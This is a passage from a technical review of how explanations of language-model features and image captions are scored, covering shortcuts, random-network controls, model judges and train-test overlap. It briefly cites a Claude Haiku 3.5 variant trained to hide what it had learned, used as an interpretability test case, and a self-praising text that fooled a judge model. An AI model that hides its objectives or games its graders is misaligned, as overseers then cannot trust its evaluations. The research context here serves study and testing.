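Chen needed two attempts to remove the position clue. The first joined four stored texts into one passage, but this only moved the peaks to the centres of the four pieces, and a rule using those positions scored 0.496. For each of 49 features, Chen then cut ten 64-token windows from ordinary web text, five containing an activating token at a random position and five chosen at random.

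The table gives simulation scores. With a *shuffled* explanation, the scorer reads a text written for another feature.

| Test texts | Fixed-position rule | Jev | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored 17-token texts | 0.72 | 0.478 | 0.386 |
| Joined passages | 0.496 | 0.476 | – |
| Web text, random position | 0.015 | 0.331 | 0.194 |
| Same web text, shuffled explanation | – | 0.013 | 0.019 |

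On the repaired texts, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one, so nearly all of its score depends on the right explanation. Most of the score (0.285) also comes from finding the right tokens within a window. The lower scores on web text do not measure how much the position clue had helped, because the web texts are also longer and include more random ones.

A high score for an explanation-free rule shows that the data contain a shortcut, whether or not the scorer uses it. If the scorer does poorly with shuffled explanations, it is not relying on a shortcut that works for every feature or on a general sense of which tokens tend to activate features. Chen would count a score as evidence about an explanation only if both controls score low. That seems too strict when the scorer cannot see the clue that the rule uses, as with GPT-4 and the order of the excerpts.

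Neither control shows that an explanation is precise. An explanation from a random feature is usually unrelated, so even a broad explanation like "animals" would easily outscore it for a neuron that responds to pets. Swapping explanations between similar features would be a harder test, much like Lek and colleagues' use of near-twin texts for NLAs.

### Features of networks that never learned anything

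Even when an explanation is right and a scorer reads it carefully, the score may provide no information about what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had new weights with the same mean and variance as the originals, and others had the weights from before training. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored explanations for 100 features from each SAE.

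In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. The two sets of scores differed more in small models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector in a trained model with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell close to chance. Their scoring code was based on delphi, so it may have marked texts as Chen describes. If it did, the drop in scores also suggests that Llama was not simply following the marks.

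The random networks probably score well because they preserve the identity of the input tokens. Each token always enters the network as the same vector, and an SAE can still pick it out after several layers of random weights. One feature of an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and its explanation correctly named that word.

To measure how far features go beyond single words, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy

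$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top excerpts. It is zero for a feature that responds to one token. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it stayed lower. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had high-scoring explanations.

A comparison with random networks can rule out that a good average score comes only from the text and the network's architecture, but it doesn't test whether a particular explanation is true. Heap and colleagues add that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, but that the average score does not show that they do.

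### Descriptions that only repeat the input

Descriptions of single activations need another control, because the model that writes them has its own knowledge. Given an activation from the words "United States", it could recover those words and then add "dollar" from that knowledge, whether or not the target model had computed it.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two older methods related to NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's processing of a prompt and lets the model continue the text. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. On six sets of simple facts, such as countries' currencies, LIT answered 64% correctly for Llama 3.1 8B and Patchscopes 38%. A text-only baseline, the same Llama model given the original words and no activations, also answered 64% correctly. For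 Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline scored 68% and LIT 61%.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text matched or beat LIT on four of the six sets. Good results on these questions can therefore show that activations retain the input, but they don't show that a description reveals anything the target model added.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about invented people, which the describing model could not know. In one version the facts suited the names, in another the researchers shuffled them between people, and in a third both names and facts were fantasy. These are the results for country of origin:

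| Facts taught to the target model | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT apparently scored 0.72 by predicting the answers from the names rather than by reading what the target had learned. Otherwise, shuffling the facts should not have mattered, because the target had learned the shuffled facts too. LIT's advantage over the text-only baseline may come from its shorter answers, since only the first 20 tokens counted.

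In a reverse test, the describing model knew facts about fantasy people that the target did not. LIT still gave the correct answers 12 to 45% of the time, although the target's activations could not have contained them. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck could explain the 12% but can't easily explain the 45%.

It is less clear whether the methods miss knowledge that the activations contain. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from a target that had learned the fantasy facts, and it reached only 18 to 38%. The activations may have contained little of that knowledge in usable form.

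Some NLA evaluations have the same weakness, though Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. A text's topic, its tense and the passage that comes next can all be inferred from the text itself. A natural baseline would be the summaries from the first stage of NLA training, which Claude writes from the text alone. Better evidence comes from cases where the prompt does not contain the answer, such as the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that hid what its training had taught it.

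## Using models as judges

BLEU and CIDEr count a word as right only if it appears in a reference caption. Since 2021, caption researchers have increasingly used trained models to score captions, and many of these models compare the caption with the image and need no references. Researchers who score explanations of language-model features have used models as judges from the start, but caption researchers have spent longer testing what such judges miss.

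### CLIPScore

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that each output a vector. From 400 million captioned images on the web, it learned to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric. If $v$ is the image's vector and $c$ the candidate's, then

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c,v),\ 0)$$

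The cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4 in practice, so the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores from 0 to 1. When reference captions exist, a variant called RefCLIPScore takes the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the candidate's highest cosine with any reference.

CLIPScore is good at detecting visible objects. On FOIL's captions with one wrong noun, it was 87.2% accurate without references, while CIDEr was 82.5% accurate with one reference and 90.6% with four. To check that CLIP had not just memorised web images, Hessel and colleagues compared captions from two systems on 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. CLIPScore's choice matched that of the majority of three human raters on 86% of the photographs, compared with 72% for always choosing the shorter caption.

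CLIPScore did much worse on news photographs, where it matched people's choice between two captions 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR. For a photograph of a room, it scored "The dining room at Elle Decor" higher, while people preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York, whose house tour was the reason for the picture, though nothing in the image could have settled the choice. The comparison also suited METEOR, because annotators were asked to pick the caption closer to the newspaper's own, and METEOR measures closeness to a reference.

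### Learned and prompted ratings

CLIP learned to match captions with images, which is not quite the same as grading them. Regression metrics learn from human ratings instead. According to Sarto and colleagues, Polos (2024) builds on CLIP, takes the image and the reference captions as input, and learns from ratings collected for the purpose.

Prompted judges don't need this training. CLAIR (2023) prompts a language model to rate how well the candidate caption agrees with the references. The model isn't given the image, so it can't detect mistakes in the references. FLEUR (2024) gives the image and the caption to LLaVA, a multimodal model, which outputs a score to two decimal places.

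LLaVA tends to print the same few numbers again and again, and the resulting ties make it impossible to rank similar captions. FLEUR therefore ignores the printed digits and averages over the probabilities that LLaVA gave to all ten digits in each place:

$$\text{FLEUR} = \sum_{j=1}^{2} 10^{-j} \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \cdot p(i,j)$$

where $p(i,j)$ is the probability of digit $i$ in decimal place $j$. Suppose LLaVA prints 0.85 for two captions and is certain of the 5. For one caption, the first digit had a 60% chance of being 8 and a 40% chance of being 9. For the other, it was 8 with a 60% chance and 7 with a 40% chance. The scores are then 0.89 and 0.81, and the tie is gone.

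The formula's score can differ from the average of the numbers LLaVA might print, because a language model produces the second digit after the first. If 0.89 and 0.90 are equally likely, their average is 0.895. The first digit contributes 0.85 in either case, and the second adds 0.09 if LLaVA printed 0.89 and nothing if it printed 0.90, so the score is 0.94 or 0.85.

A single label avoids this problem. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) replaces a multimodal model's output layer, which covers about 100,000 tokens, with a small one that has five outputs for the ratings 1 to 5. The new layer first learns to reproduce the original model's probabilities for those ratings, and then the rest of the model learns from human ratings. The score is again an average, so probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the ratings 3, 4 and 5 give 4.2, or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

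### Small errors, word order and negation

*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi and Agrawal, 2023) tests three metrics on pairs of captions that differ in one detail. The pairs come from questions about photographs, such as what colour the grass is, that a question-answering model had got wrong. A language model turned each question into two captions, one with the right answer and one with the wrong answer, so the errors are ones that a real system made.

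Besides CLIPScore, they tested PAC-S, which refines CLIP on better captions, and UMIC, which was trained to distinguish reference captions from deliberately damaged ones. The table shows how often each metric failed to rank the true caption first, where random guessing would fail half the time.

| True caption against | Number of pairs | CLIPScore | UMIC | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same caption with one wrong detail | 38,383 | 46.3% | 46.0% | 46.8% |
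| Its negation | 80,530 | 41.4% | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| The same words in random order | 214,354 | 34.3% | 9.2% | at least 43% |

On a sample of 2,000 pairs with one wrong detail, people failed 15.4% of the time. Some of those failures were probably due to mislabeled data, because an expert checked 100 supposedly wrong answers and found that 10 were right. No metric could reach a zero failure rate on such data, but the three metrics were barely better than guessing.

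CLIPScore's 87.2% on FOIL is better than these failure rates would suggest, mostly because the two tests involve different kinds of errors. FOIL replaces one object with another, and CLIPScore does well with objects here too. For questions about which animal is in the picture, true captions averaged 0.544 and false ones 0.436. For questions about how many things there are, false captions scored slightly higher than true ones, at 0.475 compared with 0.468.

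CLIPScore also rewards words for things in the image, even when the sentence makes no sense. For a photograph of a giraffe on brown grass, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736, while the true caption scored 0.405. Over 23,841 sets of captions, nonsense captions like this averaged 0.526 and true captions averaged 0.501. UMIC scored the true captions higher on average (0.487, against 0.354 for the nonsense), perhaps because its training data included damaged captions.

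### What the reader needs

Some descriptions are accurate but useless to the person reading them. Suppose a photograph shows a park with a sculpture in front of a gazebo. A description of the gazebo helps a blind reader if the photograph accompanies an article about gazebos, but not if the article is about sculpture. CLIPScore gives the description the same score in both cases because it doesn't take the article as input.

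In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) asked 16 blind and low-vision people to rate 68 descriptions of images in Wikipedia articles. The relevance of the details to the article predicted the overall rating about as strongly as how well people could imagine the picture. CLIPScore's correlation with the overall ratings was only 0.075. Its average fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions, so it did detect descriptions of the wrong image, but it didn't distinguish useful accurate descriptions from less useful ones.

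They then added the article to the formula. With $x$ as the vector of the article's text, the new score is

$$\cos(c,x) + \cos(c,\ v-x)$$

The first term rewards descriptions that fit the article, and the second rewards descriptions that convey what the image adds to the article. The correlation rose to 0.201 for blind and low-vision raters, and from 0.139 to 0.331 for sighted raters who saw the image. With only 68 descriptions, a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be significant at the 5% level, so the result for blind and low-vision raters is weak evidence at most.

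A follow-up gives more reason for doubt. In *ContextRef*, Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) collected 204 descriptions from Wikipedia and altered each in up to ten ways that should lower its score. They tested the formula with the article, as well as metrics based on the average log-probability a model assigns to the description's tokens, given the image and the article. They then trained one metric of each type on both human ratings and altered descriptions. The table shows how often the score fell as it should on the held-out fifth of the data, which is only about 41 descriptions.

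| Alteration | CLIP with article | After training | Log-probability | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of another image | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Article from another image | 43.9% | 48.8% | 58.5% | 65.9% |
| Words in random order | 67.6% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Irrelevant sentence at the end | 80.5% | 100% | 2.4% | 19.5% |
| Whole description repeated | 65.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

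The log-probability metric always gave a repeated description a higher score because it averages over tokens, and the second copy is easy to predict. If the tokens in the first copy have an average log-probability of −3 and those in the second −0.5, the average for the whole text rises to −1.75. Training fixed most of CLIP's failures but not its handling of the article. Even the version that includes the article in its formula gave a lower score less than half the time when the article was wrong, so the higher correlations of 2022 may not have come from matching descriptions to articles.

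### The metrics of 2026

The obvious remedy is to train a metric on the errors it misses. In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) first train a model to distinguish true captions from false ones, using the image and caption together as input. The false captions include shuffled text, repetitive text, and captions in which a language model changed a detail. They then train the model on human ratings and compare it with FLEUR and with VQAScore, the probability that a question-answering model outputs "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes.

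| Test | CLIPScore | FLEUR | VQAScore | BEiTScore | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, swapped objects | 61.2% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 88.6% | 99.0% |
| VALSE, whether something is present or absent | 74.6% | 87.1% | 95.0% | 96.2% | – |
| Winoground, all comparisons right | 8.5% | 28.8% | 44.8% | 34.5% | 85.5% |
| Long captions with a late error | 0.0% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 90.7% | – |

Newer metrics have clearly improved on swapped objects and on presence and absence, which is the closest of these tests to negation. Winoground remains hard. Each item has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, and a metric must match them correctly in both directions. Guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. CLIPScore does worse because it gives two captions with the same words nearly the same score, so whichever image scores higher with one caption usually scores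 higher with the other too.

CLIPScore gets 0% on long captions because CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens and the errors come later. The true and false captions therefore get identical scores, which count as failures. The other metrics' high scores might partly reflect differences in style, since people wrote the true captions in this test and GPT-4o wrote the false ones. A baseline without images would be a useful check.

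Removing the first stage of BEiTScore's training lowered its correlation with human ratings in the Nebula dataset only from 0.567 to 0.563. But its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 73.7% on long captions and from 34.5% to 27.0% on Winoground. Agreement with ratings of mostly short captions is therefore weak evidence that a metric can detect specific errors.

RIGEL reaches 98.7% on FOIL without reference captions, so detecting a single wrong noun in a caption is nearly solved. But neither RIGEL nor BEiTScore receives the article around an image, so both would give the description of the gazebo the same score in either article.

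### Rating a feature or predicting its activations

Researchers use model judges for features in two ways. One is to ask the model for a direct rating, as FLEUR does. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare methods of training SAEs. GPT-4o receives the excerpts that activate a feature most and returns a one-sentence description, a category and a score from 1 to 5. A clear pattern without exceptions scores 5, one or two exceptions lower the score to 4, and no pattern scores 1.

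The interpretability score measures only how consistent the excerpts are, not how accurate the description is that GPT-4o writes in the same reply. One feature was active on "act", "acting" and "acted". If GPT-4o had described it as "verbs of motion", the description would have been wrong, but the excerpts would still have met the rubric's standard for a 5. A feature that responds to a single word can also get a 5, and Heap and colleagues found such features even in networks with random weights.

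ScopeSAE's features scored 4.44 on average and the next best method's scored 4.25, with 100 features each. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.11, so this gap alone would not be decisive. However, ScopeSAE also led at every other sparsity setting.

Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores for 100 features with scores from people given the same instructions. The scores were identical for 91 features, one point apart for seven and two points apart for two. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because high scores are so common. If GPT-4o and the people each gave 60% of features a 5, 30% a 4 and 10% a 3, they would agree on 46% of them by chance. Even so, 91% agreement is good evidence that GPT-4o applies this rubric much as people do. But this is a single check on 100 features, and it can't show that the descriptions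 are right, because neither GPT-4o nor the people graded the descriptions.

The other way is to have the model use an explanation to predict activations, as in simulation and detection. The final score then depends on measured activations as well as the judge's answers. In a detection test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, a lenient scorer that accepts ten percentage points more of both groups gains as much on one as it loses on the other, and one that accepts everything gets 0.5. On a rubric, leniency raises the score directly. (The judges of source support for NLA explanations fall in between, since they compare each claim with a text but not with an activation.)

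An unanchored judge can reward a text for praising itself. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested UniEval, an older model that grades summaries by answering yes-or-no questions about them. They gave it a "summary" that contained only a claim to be coherent, consistent and relevant. It scored 0.905 overall, compared with 0.864 for real summaries written by people. Self-praise in an explanation of a model feature might also raise its rubric score, but it wouldn't help the scorer in a detection test tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

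### What the scorer contributes

A detection or simulation score depends on the model that reads the explanation as well as on the explanation itself, even though the score is computed against measured activations. For example, a scorer that knows little about American football may give a low score to a correct explanation about tight ends. In Chen's simulation runs on repaired web texts, the same explanations scored 0.137 higher with Jev as the scorer than with Llama 3.1 8B, so the gap must come from the scorers. Scores from different scorers are therefore not comparable. The two models differ in more than strength, so this comparison doesn't show how scores grow as scorers improve.

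A scorer's knowledge of what SAE features usually respond to can also make up for a poor explanation, since it might be enough to match a vague phrase to the right texts. Jev scored close to zero with Chen's shuffled explanations, so it gained almost nothing from general expectations alone. But those explanations came from unrelated features and gave no hint of the right answer, so the result doesn't rule out that a vague explanation may give just enough for an informed guess.

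Judges that give opinions are more at risk of favoring certain wording. He, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 to write text, then used the original models to grade it by how predictable it was. The smallest model scored text from its own fine-tuned version higher than text from the largest version (−21.1 against −24.4, where higher is better). OPT-2.7B, a larger model from another family, scored the largest version's text higher (−17.2 against −24.2). Detection does not grade an explanation's wording, so it cannot be biased in the same way. Wording still matters if the scorer reads an ambiguous phrase as the explainer meant it and a person would read it differently.

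When one model both writes and scores the explanations, as GPT-4 did in 2023 and several other models have done since, the model may make the same mistakes in both roles, as well as share habits of phrasing between them. Suppose a feature is active on Danish text, and the explainer mistakes the language for Norwegian, which looks very similar in writing. The test has ten Danish texts that activate the feature and ten English ones that do not.

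| Scorer reading "Norwegian text" | Ten English negatives | Five English and five Norwegian negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Also mistakes Danish for Norwegian | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Can tell the languages apart | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

When the negative examples are in English, a scorer that shares the explainer's mistake gives the false explanation a perfect score, even though every activation is a real measurement. Norwegian negatives lower that score, but only someone who suspects the confusion would think to add them. A second scorer from another model family, or a person who reads Danish, could reveal the problem using the original texts.

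## Checking the scores against people and against repetition

A caption metric is useful only if it tends to prefer the captions that people prefer, so researchers test it on captions that people have already rated. Researchers who score feature explanations have relied on two other checks. They try a scoring formula on neurons whose function they already know, and they score the same features again to see whether the scores are consistent.

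### Agreement in order

The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which depends only on order. It takes every pair of captions with different human ratings and checks whether the metric puts the better-rated one first. If the metric gets $C$ pairs right and $D$ wrong, among $n$ captions whose ratings take $m$ different values, the version that papers on caption metrics usually report is

$$\tau = \frac{2(C-D)}{n^2(m-1)/m}$$

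Suppose people rate four captions 5, 4, 4 and 1. The two 4s are tied, which leaves five pairs to order. A metric that orders four of them correctly and one incorrectly has $C-D=3$ and a τ of 0.56. A metric that orders all five correctly gets only 0.94, because the formula reaches 1 only when all rating levels are equally common.

Most published values of τ come from six collections of ratings:

| Collection | Size | Ratings per caption | Share with the lowest score |
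|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | About 17,000 ratings | 3 | 58% |
| Flickr8k-CF | About 145,000 ratings by crowd workers | About 3 | 88% |
| Composite | About 12,000 ratings | 1 | 28% |
| Polaris (2024) | 131,020 ratings by 550 people | 3.0 on average | 24% of the test set |
| Nebula (2024) | Mean ratings of 32,978 captions | Only the mean is public | 26% of the test set |
| Spica (2025) | 333,397 ratings by 2,360 people | 2.9 on average | 26% of the test set |

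One group at Keio University built the last three, each alongside a metric trained on it. *Polos* (Wada, Kaneda and colleagues, 2024) introduced Polaris, *DENEB* (Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura, 2024) introduced Nebula, and *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) introduced Spica and a metric called Pearl. The averages hide large differences between captions. In Polaris, 63% of the captions have a single rating, almost always the lowest on the scale, while the rest have several.

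People don't agree perfectly either. On Flickr8k, *SPICE* (2016) reports a τ of 0.73 between human raters and 0.45 between its own metric and the human ratings. By early 2024 the best metric had reached about 0.56.

### Whose ratings they are

Raters have to see a photograph to judge its caption, so these collections record the opinions of sighted people. Blind readers are among the main users of image descriptions, and they may want different things from a caption.

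The evidence on this is limited but fairly encouraging. In their 2022 study of Wikipedia images, Kreiss and colleagues had sighted people rate the same 68 descriptions as the blind and low-vision participants. The two groups' average ratings correlated significantly on every question, including overall quality. The sighted raters answered once before seeing the image and once after. Kreiss and colleagues later noted in *ContextRef* that the answers given after seeing the image were slightly closer to those of the blind raters.

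Blind and low-vision raters tended to prefer longer descriptions, while sighted raters' scores had no correlation with length. Many guidelines for image descriptions recommend brevity, so a metric that learns from sighted ratings could reinforce advice that suits blind and low-vision readers poorly. Both groups in this study had read the article around the image. The usual rating datasets treat a caption's quality as independent of where the image appears, so their ratings may match blind readers' needs less well than the 2022 correlations suggest.

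The gap seems wider for charts, diagrams and equations. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (Cardia, Angileri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of automatic descriptions for blind readers and found that the studies relied heavily on text-overlap metrics, which capture usefulness and trust poorly.

### Test captions in the training data

Polos, DENEB and Pearl all learn from human ratings, so a fair test needs captions they have not trained on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for overlap between the training and test sets in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* by matching images pixel by pixel and captions word for word. The table shows how much of each test set also appears, with human ratings, in each training set.

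| Training set | Polaris test | Nebula test | Spica test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris (trains Polos) | 0 | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula (trains DENEB) | 50.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Spica (trains Pearl and RIGEL) | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The Spica training set contains 68.4% of the ratings in the Polaris test set. For 96.7% of the shared captions, the mean rating is identical in both sets, so a metric trained on Spica has been trained on those test answers. The two Flickr8k collections do not overlap with any of the three training sets. Composite shares at most one rated caption with each, although almost half of its entries use an image that is also in Spica's training set.

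To find out whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl and DENEB with and without the duplicates, three times each. Pearl scored 61.3 points (hundredths of τ) on the Polaris test set with the duplicates and 57.6 without them. Some of that drop could come from having less training data, so they compared two parts of the same test set. The duplicates had raised Pearl's score by 6.4 points on captions it had trained on and by 1.2 points on images it had never seen. The 5.2-point difference (95% interval 4.1 to 6.4) looks like memorization.

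Two further results support that reading. When the researchers removed an equal amount of similar data but left the duplicates in, Pearl kept its full advantage on the duplicated captions. That advantage also grew with each pass over the training data, from 2.5 points after the first to 10.4 after the fifth, while scores on all other captions stayed within half a point. The 10.4-point gap is based on only one training run for each side. The gap after the third pass, based on eight runs against three, was about 7.3 points.

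DENEB's memorization effect was only 0.3 points, with an interval that includes zero, even though half of the Polaris test set was in its training data. Part of the reason is that the collections store ratings differently. Spica lists a caption once for every rating, so Pearl is trained on each duplicated caption an average of 6.4 times per pass, while Nebula lists each caption once with its mean rating. The same small neural network gained 8.4 points from Spica's duplicates and 3.2 from Nebula's. The type of model also matters. A *ridge regression*, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, gained only about 2 points from either collection's duplicates.

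None of this undermines the main results for Polos, DENEB, Pearl or RIGEL, because each paper tested its metric on sets that barely overlap with its training data. Overlap becomes a problem when later papers compare metrics across collections or train a metric on several at once. BEiTScore, for example, was trained on both Polaris and Nebula, and the Polaris part contains 24.4% of the Nebula test set. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain it, so nobody knows whether its reported correlation of 0.567 on Nebula is too high.

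### Two abilities in one number

Even without duplicates, a high τ can overstate how well a metric ranks acceptable captions, because τ also measures a different skill, spotting the very bad ones. About a quarter of the captions in the newer test sets have the lowest possible score, and most of those don't belong to the image.

The split is exact. Let $L$ be the $n_L$ captions with the lowest score and $A$ the $n_A$ captions above it. Pairs within $L$ are ties and don't count. There are $n_L n_A$ pairs with one caption from each group, and the metric orders a share of them correctly that is, by definition, its AUC for telling the groups apart. Right minus wrong pairs therefore comes to

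$$n_L n_A\,(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$$

Within $A$, where the ratings take $m_A$ values, rearranging the definition of τ gives

$$C_A - D_A = \tau_A \cdot \frac{n_A^2\,(m_A-1)}{2\,m_A}$$

Putting both into the formula for τ yields

$$\tau = \underbrace{\frac{2m}{m-1}\cdot\frac{n_L n_A}{n^2}\,(2\,\text{AUC}-1)}_{\text{detection}} \; + \; \underbrace{\frac{m\,(m_A-1)}{(m-1)\,m_A}\cdot\frac{n_A^2}{n^2}\,\tau_A}_{\text{ranking}}$$

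In a test set with five rating levels where 25% of captions have the lowest score, the detection weight is $2.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.469$ and the ranking weight is $\frac{15}{16} \times 0.75^2 = 0.527$. If a metric separates the lowest-rated captions from the rest with an AUC of 0.96, detection contributes $0.469 \times (2 \times 0.96 - 1) = 0.43$. If its τ among the rest is 0.35, ranking contributes $0.527 \times 0.35 = 0.18$. The total is 0.62, and 70% of it comes from detection. A metric with the same AUC that ordered the rest at random would still get 0.43.

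Real metrics are much like this example. Detection accounts for 68 to 73% of the best metric's τ on the three newer test sets, 86% on Flickr8k-Expert and 97% on Flickr8k-CF. Nearly all recent metrics have an AUC of about 0.96 or higher on the newer sets, so they barely differ in detection.

The task is also easy. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP's text vectors to compare each candidate with its closest reference caption, without the image. On Polaris and Spica, this comparison alone separated captions whose only rating was the lowest from all others with an AUC of 0.98.

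Some metrics change order when the captions with the lowest score are excluded. On all three newer test sets, CLIPScore beats single-word BLEU when every caption counts but loses to it among captions above the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the words in the reference captions help BLEU pick up small differences in quality, while CLIP learned only to tell matching captions from mismatched ones.

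### Thirty-three metrics, ranked again

Zhang and colleagues compared 33 metrics after removing duplicates. The table gives 100 times τ for some of them, computed over all captions. RIGEL has no ranked score on Polaris because its only public version was trained on Spica.

| Metric | Polaris test | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B as a judge, with references | 60.5 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
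| Ridge regression on SigLIP vectors | 59.5 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| DENEB | 58.3 | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| Polos | 58.9 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| Pearl | 57.6 (61.3 with the duplicates) | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| RIGEL, with references | Not ranked | 59.0 | 66.3 |

General multimodal models that were prompted for a rating, with no training on human scores, ranked highest on the newer sets. RIGEL, a similar model that was trained on human scores, ranked first on the older sets. Pearl ranked twelfth on Polaris after the duplicates were removed, but would have ranked first if they had been kept.

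The ridge regression result is more awkward for people who design learned metrics. The regression came fourth on all three newer sets, ahead of Polos, DENEB and Pearl, although some of the gaps are too small to be sure of. Part of its advantage comes from SigLIP, a newer encoder than CLIP. But a ridge regression on the CLIP vectors that Polos uses also did about as well as Polos on those sets, so Polos's more elaborate design added no consistent gain.

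The newer sets are large but poor at separating good metrics. Of the nine comparisons they allow between Polos, DENEB and Pearl, one was statistically significant. On the older sets, eight of nine were significant, and Pearl always ranked first and Polos last. Much of the newer sets' data consists of obvious mismatches and repeated ratings of the same caption. The Polaris test set has only 539 pairs of differently rated captions for the same image, compared with 14,605 in Flickr8k-Expert.

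Large language models used as judges tend to give higher scores to their own writing, which is partly why Hirano and colleagues built Pearl without one. The existing collections can't show whether this bias affects the ranking. A small technical change in how the researchers read off InternVL's rating also moved its score on Flickr8k-Expert by 2.4 to 3 points, more than the gaps between some judges.

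Zhang and colleagues propose five rules for future comparisons:

- Rank a metric on a test set only if its training data contain none of that set, and retrain it if necessary.
- Report τ over all captions and again above the lowest score. Where captions have several ratings, also report how often the metric prefers the caption of an image that people prefer.
- Compare metrics on the same random resamples of images, and correct for the number of comparisons.
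- Train a learned metric at least three times, and state which stage of training the final version comes from.
- Show how well one person's rating agrees with other people's on the same captions.

A metric can exceed the human figure in the last rule. Above the lowest score, that figure was 31.1 on Polaris, and three of the judges did significantly better. One person's rating is a noisy estimate of the average opinion, so a good metric can match the average more closely than another person does.

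### Neurons whose function is known

For features, the closest thing to a human rating is an explanation that everyone agrees on. The output neurons of a classifier have one, since each stands for a named class. Besides running the tests with halved and doubled labels, Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons to compare scoring formulas. They scored every neuron with every candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 class names, only 1,000 of the million pairs are correct. They therefore summarised the result as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and close to 0 for guessing.

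| Formula | Related feature score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Simulation on ordinary inputs | 0.88 |
| Cosine | – | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | – | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | – | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection, as accuracy | 0.80 |
| AUC | Detection, as AUC | 0.77 |
| Inverse AUPRC | Purity | 0.69 |
| Recall | Human checks of top-activating inputs | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Simulation as in 2023 | 0.66 |
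| Spearman correlation | – | 0.09 |

The first and second-to-last rows use the same formula, so the drop from 0.88 to 0.66 comes entirely from the choice of inputs. The scores are averages over image and language models. The formulas that passed the label tests occupy the top four rows.

In this test, an explanation is either right or wrong, so the result resembles the detection part of τ and doesn't show whether a formula can rank two partly correct explanations.

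Human ratings could fill that gap, but in most human studies of neuron explanations, people replace the scorer rather than check its scores. In 2023, Bills and colleagues did check the scores directly by asking people to rank several explanations of the same neuron. People tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, more consistently when the difference in scores was large. However, the raters saw the same top-activating and random excerpts as the scorer, so both could have rated an overly broad explanation too highly.

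Other human studies support related methods. Annotators could use SAEExplainer's explanations to pick out texts that activate a feature, and people applied ScopeSAE's rubric much as GPT-4o did. Neither result shows that people would rank explanations in the same order as detection scores.

### Scoring the same features again

Before asking whether a score is right, one can ask whether it comes out the same twice. van der Ben and colleagues tested this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity in July 2026. They used about 250 SAE features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

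- the corpus (two collections of general web text, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the draw, meaning which ten of a feature's 100 top-activating texts they used, with a new explanation each time
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation and the same test texts

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

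$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

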